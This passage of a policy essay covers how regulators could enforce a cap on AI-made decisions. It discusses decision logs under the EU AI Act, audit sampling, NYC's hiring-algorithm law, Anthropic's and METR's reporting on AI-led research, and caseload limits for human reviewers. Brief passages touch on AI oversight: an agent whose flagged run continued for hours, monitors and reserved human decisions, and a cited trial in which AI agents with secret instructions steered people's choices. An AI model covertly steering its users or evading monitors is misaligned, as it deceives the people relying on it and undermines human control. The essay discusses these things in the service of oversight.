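An agency can't prove that its reviewers examined their cases unless its systems recorded what the reviewers did. In the Bock and Cigna cases, the evidence existed only because the companies happened to keep it. Enforcers of a delegation cap shouldn't have to depend on luck, so the law can require a decision log, a time-stamped record of what the AI recommended, what the reviewer saw and did, and how the case ended.

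### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, score creditworthiness or select job applicants. Three articles deal with their logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation in use.
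- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum, as the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal makes clear.

None of these duties applies yet. For Annex III systems, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the regulation postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites, as one reason for changing the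 Act, delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

Six months of logs is not enough to check an annual cap. If the example agency spreads its 300,000 human decisions evenly over the year and deletes each entry after six months, an auditor who arrives on 1 January will find only about 150,000 entries. Articles 19 and 26 also require the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue for a longer one. A cap would work better if it required agencies to keep logs long enough to cover the full year, the audit and the time people have to challenge a decision.

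### Why the reviewer may be missing from the log

Article 12 contains little about the people who use a system. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for systems used in benefits, credit or hiring. Even the biometric list does not require logs to record what the verifiers looked at or for how long.

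It is debatable whether the general duty covers reviewers anyway. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, a log of inputs, outputs, times and errors is not enough to comply, because it would miss the unclear roles, careless delegation or poorly exercised oversight behind many serious failures. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction itself. A provider might reply that legislators could have required all logs to identify reviewers but did so only for biometric systems. This is a strong reply, and no court can settle the question until the duties apply.

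Providers will probably log what the technical standards specify. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a standard is presumed to conform with the Act once the Commission has reviewed that standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The draft logging standard is the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), which submitted it for comment in May 2026 and expects to publish it in May 2027.

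The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, so that an authority can check whether the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agency whose software works as designed could pass that check even if its reviewers never opened a file. The draft does have a clause on the people involved in review, but it appears under biometric identification.

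Two details of the draft would help an enforcer. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the agency or provider would have to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its source. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If a reviewer closes a case without opening the file, the failure to open it would therefore count as an event, although the definition alone does not require anyone to log it.

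The European draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, says that an earlier draft required a log entry when a user or operator intervened. A system built on that rule might record every override but no approvals, since a reviewer who approves a recommendation has arguably not intervened. The enforcer would then lack records of the cases most in doubt.

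A separate draft covers human oversight. The contents list of its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes overload and testing for automation bias, but again puts reviewers' independence and the documentation of their reviews under biometric systems. Germany's public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Critics may struggle to change the first editions of these standards. Under a temporary fast track, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response can skip the final vote, and the drafters deal with comments in the next version.

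Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many will point to an organisational chart as proof. It wants them to record the reviewer's name, the reviewer's authority to decide, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Enforcing a cap on AI decision-making would also require records from when the system is working normally, because that is when most sign-offs without review happen.

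### A stricter rule for American brokers

American brokerage firms must review their employees' correspondence with customers, and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires a record of each review. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date of the review and any action the firm took over a significant regulatory problem. Under FINRA's rule, merely opening a message is not sufficient review. Federal rules generally require firms to keep business communications for three years.

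Even this rule doesn't require a record of how long the reviewer spent or what else she consulted. But a brokerage that could show only that its email system was working would not comply with it, whereas an agency with the same kind of evidence might satisfy Article 12.

### What a decision log should contain

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating the recommendation, the decision and its execution, with a minimum log entry for each. Separate entries help enforce a cap on AI decision-making because they can show whether a person decided a case before the software's recommendation took effect. If the agency stopped a payment at noon and the reviewer signed at two o'clock, nobody had decided the case when the payment stopped.

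| What the system records | What the enforcer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Case number | Whether every decision letter has an entry |
| Recommendation and model version | What the software proposed, and which software it was |
| Time the case opened and time the recommendation appeared | When work began, and whether the reviewer saw the file first |
| Documents opened, and for how long | What the reviewer could have known |
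| Any view recorded before the recommendation appeared | What the reviewer would have decided without the software |
| Action | Whether the reviewer approved, changed or rejected the recommendation |
| Reason | Whether the reviewer referred to facts of the case |
| Time closed and time the decision took effect | How long the review lasted, and whether it came first |
| Batch size | How many cases one action decided |
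| Reviewer's code | Which cases the same person handled |

The agency needs an entry for all 600,000 decisions, including those no person saw, so that an enforcer can establish the total.

Logs need to include the model version because an agency may replace its software several times a year. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends unique identifiers for the datasets and for each run that produces a model. An investigator who finds a faulty recommendation can then look for other cases that the same version handled.

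The reviewer's initial view is the most informative field in the log, but it takes the most time to collect. The software has to hide its recommendation until she has read the file and entered a provisional decision. If she writes "pay" and approves a refusal a minute later, the enforcer can ask what changed her mind, but if she writes "refuse" and the software also recommends refusal, her approval is no longer suspicious. An agency that found this too slow for every case could require it for a random tenth, or 30,000 of its 300,000 human decisions.

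Storage is not a serious obstacle. At ten kilobytes an entry, a year's log would take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

### Three invented entries

Suppose the example agency handles benefit claims, and its software recommends refusal in each of the following entries.

| | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | R07 | R12 | R19 |
| Model version | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
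| Case opened | 09:02:10 | 11:30:00 | 15:05:00 |
| Documents opened | Application, three payslips, employer's letter | None | Application, for 20 seconds |
| View recorded beforehand | "Pay, hours cut in March" | None | None |
| Recommendation appeared | 09:10:30 | 11:30:00 | 15:05:00 |
| Action | Rejected the recommendation and paid | Approved | Approved |
| Reason | "Software used January income. March and April are below the limit" | "Agree" | "Income confirmed" |
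| Case closed | 09:14:10 | 11:31:00 | 15:16:00 |
| Batch size | 1 | 40 | 1 |

Entry A shows a genuine review. R07 read the file, formed a view, saw the recommendation and explained what was wrong with it. Entry B is a nominal sign-off of 40 refusals at once.

Entry C is ambiguous. R19 had the case open for 11 minutes but looked at one document for only 20 seconds. He may have phoned the employer to confirm the claimant's income, or he may have been away from his desk. A phone record or a note of the call would settle the question. Without such evidence, this case would count against the agency under a law that treats doubtful cases as decided by AI.

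An enforcer can calculate handle time by subtracting the opening time from the closing time and dividing by the batch size. Entry A took 12 minutes and entry C took 11. Entry B took one minute for 40 cases, or 1.5 seconds each. If the system instead wrote 40 separate entries and gave each the full minute, the entries would add up to 40 minutes of work when R12 spent only one.

The override rate also depends on batch size. The three entries cover 42 cases, and one was an override, so the true rate is 2.4%. Counting entries instead of cases would give 33%. Of the 41 approvals, 40 came in a batch, or about 98%. Judging whether an override rate is suspiciously low is harder and requires a larger sample and some statistics.

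An average can hide how little time most cases got. The three reviewers spent 24 minutes on 42 cases, an average of 34 seconds, but no case took close to that. The median, the time for the middle case, was 1.5 seconds, which is a much better measure of the time a typical applicant's case got. An agency should report the full distribution of handle times and mark which cases were handled in batches.

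Under the signature rule, people decided all 42 cases. After reading the log, the enforcer finds that the AI decided 40 of them and a person clearly decided only one. Entry C is still unresolved, so the AI share is at least 95%.

### How a log can mislead

A long handle time may only mean that a screen was idle. The system can record pauses in activity, but an automatic rule that subtracts them would penalise careful readers, because a reviewer reading a medical report may not touch the mouse for five minutes.

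Reviewers or their managers can also fake activity in the log. A short script can open every payslip, wait 45 seconds and approve the case, and the resulting entry will look much like entry C or better. Identical waits would reveal the script, but it is easy to vary them. Software can also write plausible reasons. The log becomes weaker evidence once staff know which fields an enforcer examines, because opening documents is much easier than reading them. Seeded cases are harder to pass by clicking alone because the reviewer has to find an actual error.

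Logs can also understate the time spent on a case, because they miss work done outside the system. A caseworker who discusses a difficult claim with a colleague, visits the applicant or reads a paper file may leave a two-minute entry for two hours' work. Financial firms have had a related problem. From late 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms whose staff did business through personal phones and messaging apps, where the firms kept no record. A benefits agency could reduce the gap by adding a log field for calls, visits and consultations, which an auditor could check against phone bills or travel claims.

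Missing entries may be the most serious problem, because an analysis of the surviving log won't reveal them. Suppose the agency sent 600,000 decision letters but can produce only 588,000 log entries, and it says people made the missing 12,000 decisions. If the law treats decisions without evidence of who made them as AI-made, the AI total rises from 300,000 to 312,000, which is 52% of all decisions and over the cap.

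### Protecting the log from changes

Write-once storage prevents anyone from editing or deleting an entry before its retention period ends. American brokers may use it for their electronic records, or choose a system that keeps a complete audit trail of each change, including who made it and when. The audit trail is more practical for an agency that has to correct honest mistakes, because the original entry stays visible beside the correction.

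The agency still controls its own storage, so a copy or proof outside the agency adds protection. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes:

1. The system calculates a code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code.
2. Each night, it sends the latest code to the regulator.
3. An auditor later recalculates the chain and compares the result with the code the regulator holds.

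If somebody alters or removes an entry, the codes will no longer match. The agency could rebuild its chain to hide the change, but it could not replace the code it had already sent. This method discloses nothing about the applicants, but it cannot restore a deleted entry, so an enforcer may also want an independent body to hold a full copy. VDE reports that the draft international standard would allow outside access only for authorized recipients who can keep the logs confidential and secure, and delete them when no longer needed.

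Neither method shows whether an entry was true when it was made. Write-once storage preserves a click made by a script just as it preserves one made by a reviewer. To test the entries, the enforcer has to compare them with records the agency created for other purposes. Payroll may show that R12 was on holiday when she supposedly approved 40 refusals. The document server may have no record of sending the payslips that R07 supposedly opened. Door-pass and remote-login records can show whether a reviewer was working at all.

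These comparisons work best when different people control the records. A manager who can edit the decision log will find it harder to change the payroll and the document server to match, especially if outside companies run them. A determined agency could still have one employee log in as another, so the checks make forgery harder but don't rule it out.

### The objection that logs put reviewers under surveillance

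A decision log records when a reviewer starts work, what she reads and how often she disagrees with the software. Many employees would regard this as intrusive, and European data protection law treats it as personal data. Managers could also use the log to set targets like NaviHealth's, which would discourage careful review, or use its precise handle times to identify the slowest reviewers and press them to speed up.

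The rules and drafts offer some protection. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to notify affected workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system at work. The AI Act also classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so an agency that used AI to grade its reviewers from the log would take on further duties. According to VDE, the draft international standard would include user IDs only "where privacy permits". Enforcers are right to worry about that wording, because an agency might cite privacy to leave out the reviewer altogether.

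Identifying each reviewer by a stable code such as R07 would address much of the concern, because an auditor could see that one person signed 40 cases in a minute without learning who she is. The payroll check still requires a list linking codes to names. An independent officer could hold that list and release a name only for a specific investigation.

The law could also limit what the agency records about reviewers and how it uses those records. An enforcer needs to know which documents a reviewer opened, but does not need her keystrokes or a webcam recording. Managers could see handling times by team, but the law could forbid them to use individual times for pay or discipline unless they suspect forgery. These limits would make it harder for the agency to find a careless reviewer early, but they seem worthwhile because a reviewer who expects her manager to punish slow work has a reason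 to stop reading.

The log can also protect reviewers. When a wrong decision carries R12's signature, the agency may blame her. If the log records that her manager assigned her 2,000 cases that day, she can show that she had no time to read them.

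## Checking what organisations report about themselves

Most people outside an organisation will never see its decision log, only a figure the organisation calculated from it, such as the example agency's claim that people made 300,000 of its 600,000 decisions. A regulator can accept that figure, make the agency hire an auditor, or send its own auditors.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Cost |
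|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | Complete, but it chooses what to publish | None | Lowest, and the organisation bears it |
| An auditor the organisation hires | Whatever the client provides | Limited, because the client can hire someone else next year | The organisation pays the fee |
| A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Greatest, unless politicians interfere | The public pays for skilled staff |

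These tendencies have exceptions. The New York City department that enforces the city's hiring-algorithm law is a public authority, but the law gave it little power to look inside companies. Anthropic let a nonprofit see a great deal, on the condition that Anthropic could delete anything from the published report.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. Each year, the employer hires an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different races and genders, and posts the report on its website. Employers do not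 have to report whether a person reviewed each application. The law relies on employers to disclose where they use AI, as a delegation cap would if regulators relied on self-reporting.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would therefore apply to an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and work experience 30% each, but not to one that uses the same tool and gives each factor a third. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the companies themselves decide which description fits.

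About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The students found no audit posted by the other 373 employers, but that did not show that any of them had broken the law. Some may have used no such software, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been looking for an auditor, posted the report somewhere obscure, or completed an audit and kept it private. The study calls this null compliance, a situation in which outsiders can count the organisations that comply but not those that don't.

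The published audits were probably not typical either. Nearly all reported an impact ratio above 0.8, meaning the tool selected the less favoured group at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured one. American regulators often treat a lower ratio as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach 0.8, but an employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

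An independent auditor may still see too little. Most employers lease their software, and *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could therefore seek out an undemanding auditor without breaking the rules.

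### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. DCWP had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

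The 17 potential violations were unproven, and one company may account for several, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The difference between one and 17 is still striking because both teams reviewed the same employers. DCWP's reviews were not thorough, even though it is a public agency.

DCWP had particular trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that disclosed nothing could therefore be harder to catch than one that partly complied. Complaints were a poor substitute for disclosure, since applicants who receive no notice often do not know that software screened them. The law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints at the time of the study.

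The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a state audit reported by City & State (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may mean agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, but it doesn't show how many tools went unreported.

A delegation cap could avoid much of this by requiring every organisation in a regulated sector to file a return, even if it claims to use no AI. Failing to file would be a violation, and an auditor could check any return that reported no AI use. The return should also cover all decisions, including those the organisation believes fall outside the cap, so that the regulator can check how the organisation decided which ones the cap covers.

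### Anthropic's figure for work that its AI leads

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their work they delegate to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Pistillo and colleagues, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. This is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work in any part of the research it measured.

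The 26% therefore does not measure the share of decisions that AI made. People approved all of that work, but the figure does not show whether they formed a judgment on it. Because it is an average, it can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

Anthropic said in the same September post that its own models made the ratings. A model that consistently rated tasks too high would inflate the 26%, but this could hardly explain the whole increase from less than 1%. A change in the rating model or its instructions between February and August could explain more of it. An outside auditor could check this by having several people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

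The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a statement of the model's conflict of interest. Few outside auditors would get such access, but a model cannot independently assess the company that made it.

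### METR's assessment and its redactions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a more independent reviewer. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and lack of detail. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, outsiders could not fully check the case because the company relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data.

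METR then spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and it interviewed about 15 staff. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

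Access helped METR interpret the employees' own estimates. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. A regulator with only the polls could have badly overestimated the speedup.

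The public can check little of METR's reasoning. According to passages that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some information altogether. METR's findings depended on redacted material, and METR was allowed to say so and to disclose what kind of access it had. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment. Outsiders have particular reason to want the company's claim about this checked.

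Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against showing the full report to a regulator that must keep it secret.

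Earlier reviews show that redaction can do less damage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what readers would miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a joint exercise with four developers, stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

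Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models. McCandlish says that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions. Even so, METR needs an invitation for its next assessment, and a company can decline to invite a reviewer it finds too critical. There is no evidence that this influenced METR, whose May review was openly critical. A legal right of access, like that of supervisors who examine firms from the inside, would remove the need for an invitation.

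METR also studied the speed of research, which is a different subject from who decides. Its assessment neither confirms nor refutes the 26%.

### Apollo's proposal for common disclosures

A regulator could not easily compare the developers, even if every figure were accurate, because each chooses its own measures. Anthropic publishes the share of work at different levels of automation. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at the same categories of task, and that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Neither of OpenAI's measures shows who made the decisions.

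In Apollo Research's November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues propose a common set of disclosures on review and decision-making. Companies would report:

- the level of automation for each category of task, marking any line of research in which AI leads every task;
- the computing power that AI agents can spend on experiments without approval;
- how long people take to deal with problems that automated monitors flag;
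- which decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, deploying a model inside the company or shutting one down;
- how often deliberately planted flaws get past both monitors and reviewers, and how often people reject flawed proposals on the reserved decisions; and
- every case in which AI nevertheless made a reserved decision.

Reported response times depend on how the measure is worded. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company could report this as 18 minutes by counting only the time until review began, whereas Apollo's measure, which runs until somebody has dealt with the problem, would give almost three hours.

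The list of reserved decisions is the closest thing in the proposal to a delegation cap, since it would commit a company to leaving certain decisions to humans. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not specified which. If companies write their own lists, they can leave out whatever they would prefer to automate, much as New York's employers can decide that the law doesn't cover their software. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers could draw up a general list instead, which seems better.

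They do not expect a list of reserved decisions to keep people in charge on its own. In a trial they cite, participants chose the option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secret instructions to favour it, so human approval of a reserved decision may still be nominal. They also want third parties or government assessors to check what the companies report, and they doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

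### An audit of 400 files

The example agency reports that people made 300,000 of its decisions, exactly the 50% that the law requires. An auditor writes down what counts as a sign of review, then draws 400 of those decisions at random. She reads each file together with its log entry, which shows the documents opened, the handle time and the reason. She finds no sign of review in 240 files, or 60%.

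Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.048

The nominal share is therefore 60%, plus or minus 4.8 percentage points. Applying it to all 300,000 signed decisions gives the following estimates.

| | Nominal share of signed decisions | Decisions with signs of review | Human share of all 600,000 decisions |
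|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to the agency | 55.2% | 134,400 | 22.4% |
| Central estimate | 60% | 120,000 | 20% |
| Least favourable to the agency | 64.8% | 105,600 | 17.6% |

The agency claimed a human share of 50%, and the true figure is about 20%. AI made the other 80%, far above the cap.

The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size, so 400 files would give nearly the same margin of error whether the agency had 300,000 files or 3 million. If each file takes half an hour to check, the audit takes 200 hours, which is 0.5% of the time the agency's reviewers work in a year. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many files.

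The calculation accounts only for chance. The auditor may also have misread some files, so the agency should be able to respond to her findings. If it produces phone records showing that reviewers investigated 40 of the 240 cases, the nominal share falls to 50% and the human share rises to 25%. But some of the 160 files that passed may contain only staged clicks, which would lower the human share.

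Neither correction would make this agency compliant, because it claimed exactly the minimum of 300,000 human decisions and even one nominal decision would put it below that. In a closer case, another agency of the same size might claim 360,000 human decisions, and the auditor might find no sign of review in 15% of 400 files. Its human share would then be about 51%, but with the margin of error the range would be 48.9% to 53.1%, so she could not tell whether it complied. She would need about 1,800 files to tell, assuming the rate stayed at 15%.

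The auditor can also learn little about individual reviewers from the sample. With 25 reviewers, she reads about 16 files from each, so the margin of error for one person would be roughly 24 percentage points. She can show that the agency broke the cap, but she should draw more files before accusing any individual.

### How an agency could bias the sample

If the agency chose the files, the auditor's calculation would be worthless. The agency has about 120,000 decisions with signs of review and could easily give the auditor 400 of those. The auditor would then find no nominal sign-offs and might report a human share of 50%, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

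Agencies can influence a random sample too. Suppose the auditor asks for her 400 files and the agency says 80 are in storage or under appeal, then offers 80 others. If the missing files were all nominal and the replacements all show review, she will find 160 nominal sign-offs instead of 240, and the apparent human share will rise from 20% to 30%. She should refuse replacements and count any file that never arrives as nominal. The law needs the same default for other doubtful cases.

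Advance notice of the sample is just as dangerous. In one eight-hour day, the 25 reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the 400 files and write a convincing reason. A log that nobody can alter would show the real date of this work, but notes in a paper file or another computer system might not. So the auditor should copy all the records first, then draw the sample using a random number that nobody could have known in advance.

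The agency could also review cases properly only while it expects an audit. If it knows that the auditor will look only at March, it can slow down in March and go back to signing without review in April. This is much harder if the auditor draws files from the whole year, including the months before the audit was announced. A sudden rise in handle times just after the announcement would be evidence that reviewers had not been reviewing cases properly before.

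An auditor whom the agency pays could favour it without any staged evidence by choosing a more generous test. If she accepted any typed reason as a sign of review, even the word "Agree", perhaps only 100 of the same 400 files would fail. The human share would then be 37.5%, almost double the first auditor's estimate. The regulator should set the test itself and have a second auditor read some of the files without knowing the first one's findings.

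## Setting and checking caseload limits for reviewers

An auditor has to read files to find out which signatures followed a real review. To find out whether an agency could have reviewed as many cases as it claims, she needs only the number of reviewers, their working hours and an estimate of how long a review takes.

### The capacity calculation

The largest number of cases that an organisation's staff can genuinely review is:

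possible reviews = reviewers × hours per reviewer × 60 ÷ minutes per genuine review

The example agency has 25 reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours a year. If a full review takes 20 minutes on average, they can complete 25 × 1,600 × 60 ÷ 20 = 120,000 reviews a year. The agency says people made 300,000 decisions, so at least 180,000 of them can't have had a full review. Reviewing all 300,000 would take 100,000 hours, so the agency would need 63 reviewers.

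The agency will probably dispute the 20 minutes. The table shows how much depends on that figure.

| Minutes per genuine review | Reviews that 25 people can complete | Largest possible human share of 600,000 decisions | Reviewers needed for 300,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600,000 | 100% | 13 |
| 8 | 300,000 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 240,000 | 40% | 32 |
| 20 | 120,000 | 20% | 63 |
| 30 | 80,000 | 13% | 94 |

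Cutting the review time from 20 minutes to 10 doubles the number of possible reviews, but the agency still falls 60,000 short. It can comply only if each review takes eight minutes or less. Without relying on the 20-minute figure, a regulator could therefore ask the agency to show that someone can read an application, three payslips and an employer's letter, and reach a view on them, in eight minutes. The eight-minute figure assumes that reviewers do nothing else. If meetings, training and correspondence take a quarter of their time, they have six minutes per case.

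The exact figure hardly matters when a caseload is extremely high. One Cigna doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to ProPublica. At four minutes each, those denials would have taken 4,000 hours, or a month's work for 25 doctors.

### Choosing the minutes per review

A regulator can estimate the minutes by timing people who review cases properly:

1. Draw a random sample of closed cases of each type, such as renewals, new claims and disputes about income.
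2. Give the full files to experienced reviewers, but hide the software's recommendation.
3. Time the reviewers over whole working days, including their phone calls and written reasons.
4. Have other experts check the decisions, and discard the timings of anyone who made too many mistakes.
5. Average the times for each type, then weight them by the number of cases of that type that people supposedly decided.

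A reviewer who sees the recommendation may look only for facts that confirm it and finish early. A time standard based on such reviews would build in automation bias. Good software can also save time without weakening the review, for instance by finding the right payslip, so the reviewers being timed could use such tools as long as they did not see the score or the proposed decision.

Separate times for each type of case matter because hard cases take a large share of the hours. Suppose 40% of the agency's cases are renewals that take 10 minutes, 40% are new claims that take 20, and 20% are income disputes that take 40. The average case takes 20 minutes, but the disputes take up 40% of the total time.

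### The American limit on cervical smears

American medical laboratories have worked under a caseload limit for more than three decades. To read a cervical smear, or Pap test, a screener searches a slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that may lead to cancer. Most slides are normal, so a screener who hurries can report one after another as negative, and a patient may not learn of a mistake for years.

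In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cut-rate "Pap mills" gave their screeners incentives to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that before workloads were limited, some screeners were on piece rates or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Screening 200 slides in an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. Congress passed a laboratory law in 1988, and the workload limit became central to the regulations under it.

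The inspection manual of CMS (2025), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, sets out the current rule:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting the work done at every laboratory.
- Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours. A screener who spends less time at the microscope has a lower maximum, which is the hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.
- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months.
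- The laboratory must record how many slides each screener examined in each 24-hour period and how many hours it took.
- Nobody may use the limit as a performance target.

The rule allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, so a person who screens for four hours may examine up to 50 slides. The hourly pace counts as well as the daily total, so even a laboratory with very few slides could break the rule by finishing one in four minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992) also requires screeners to document the slides they examine for any other employer, so the limit applies to their combined work across jobs.

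Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that regulators chose the limit of 100 slides "without any scientific backing". PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists lower daily limits in other countries: 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy. Moriarty suggested first deciding what share of abnormal slides screeners should catch, then setting the limit at the pace that achieves it. A regulator could choose the number of minutes for each benefit claim in the same way.

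New York limits smear screening more strictly than the federal government does. It allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced screener with documented accuracy. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general limit to 100 and dropping the exception. The state would still count only hours spent examining slides, excluding breaks and other duties.

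### Counting slides that a machine has searched first

Many laboratories now use devices that search the slide before a person does. One of them, the ThinPrep Imaging System, picks out 22 small areas called fields of view. A screener who finds nothing abnormal in them may report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. Otherwise she must review the whole slide.

In 2003, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the device with a limit of 200 slides a day. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count slides until the FDA settled the question in 2010. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if she reviews it entirely by hand, and as one and a half if she does both. A screener who looks only at the selected fields on 80 slides and does both reviews on another 20 has a count of 70, which is below the ordinary limit of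 100.

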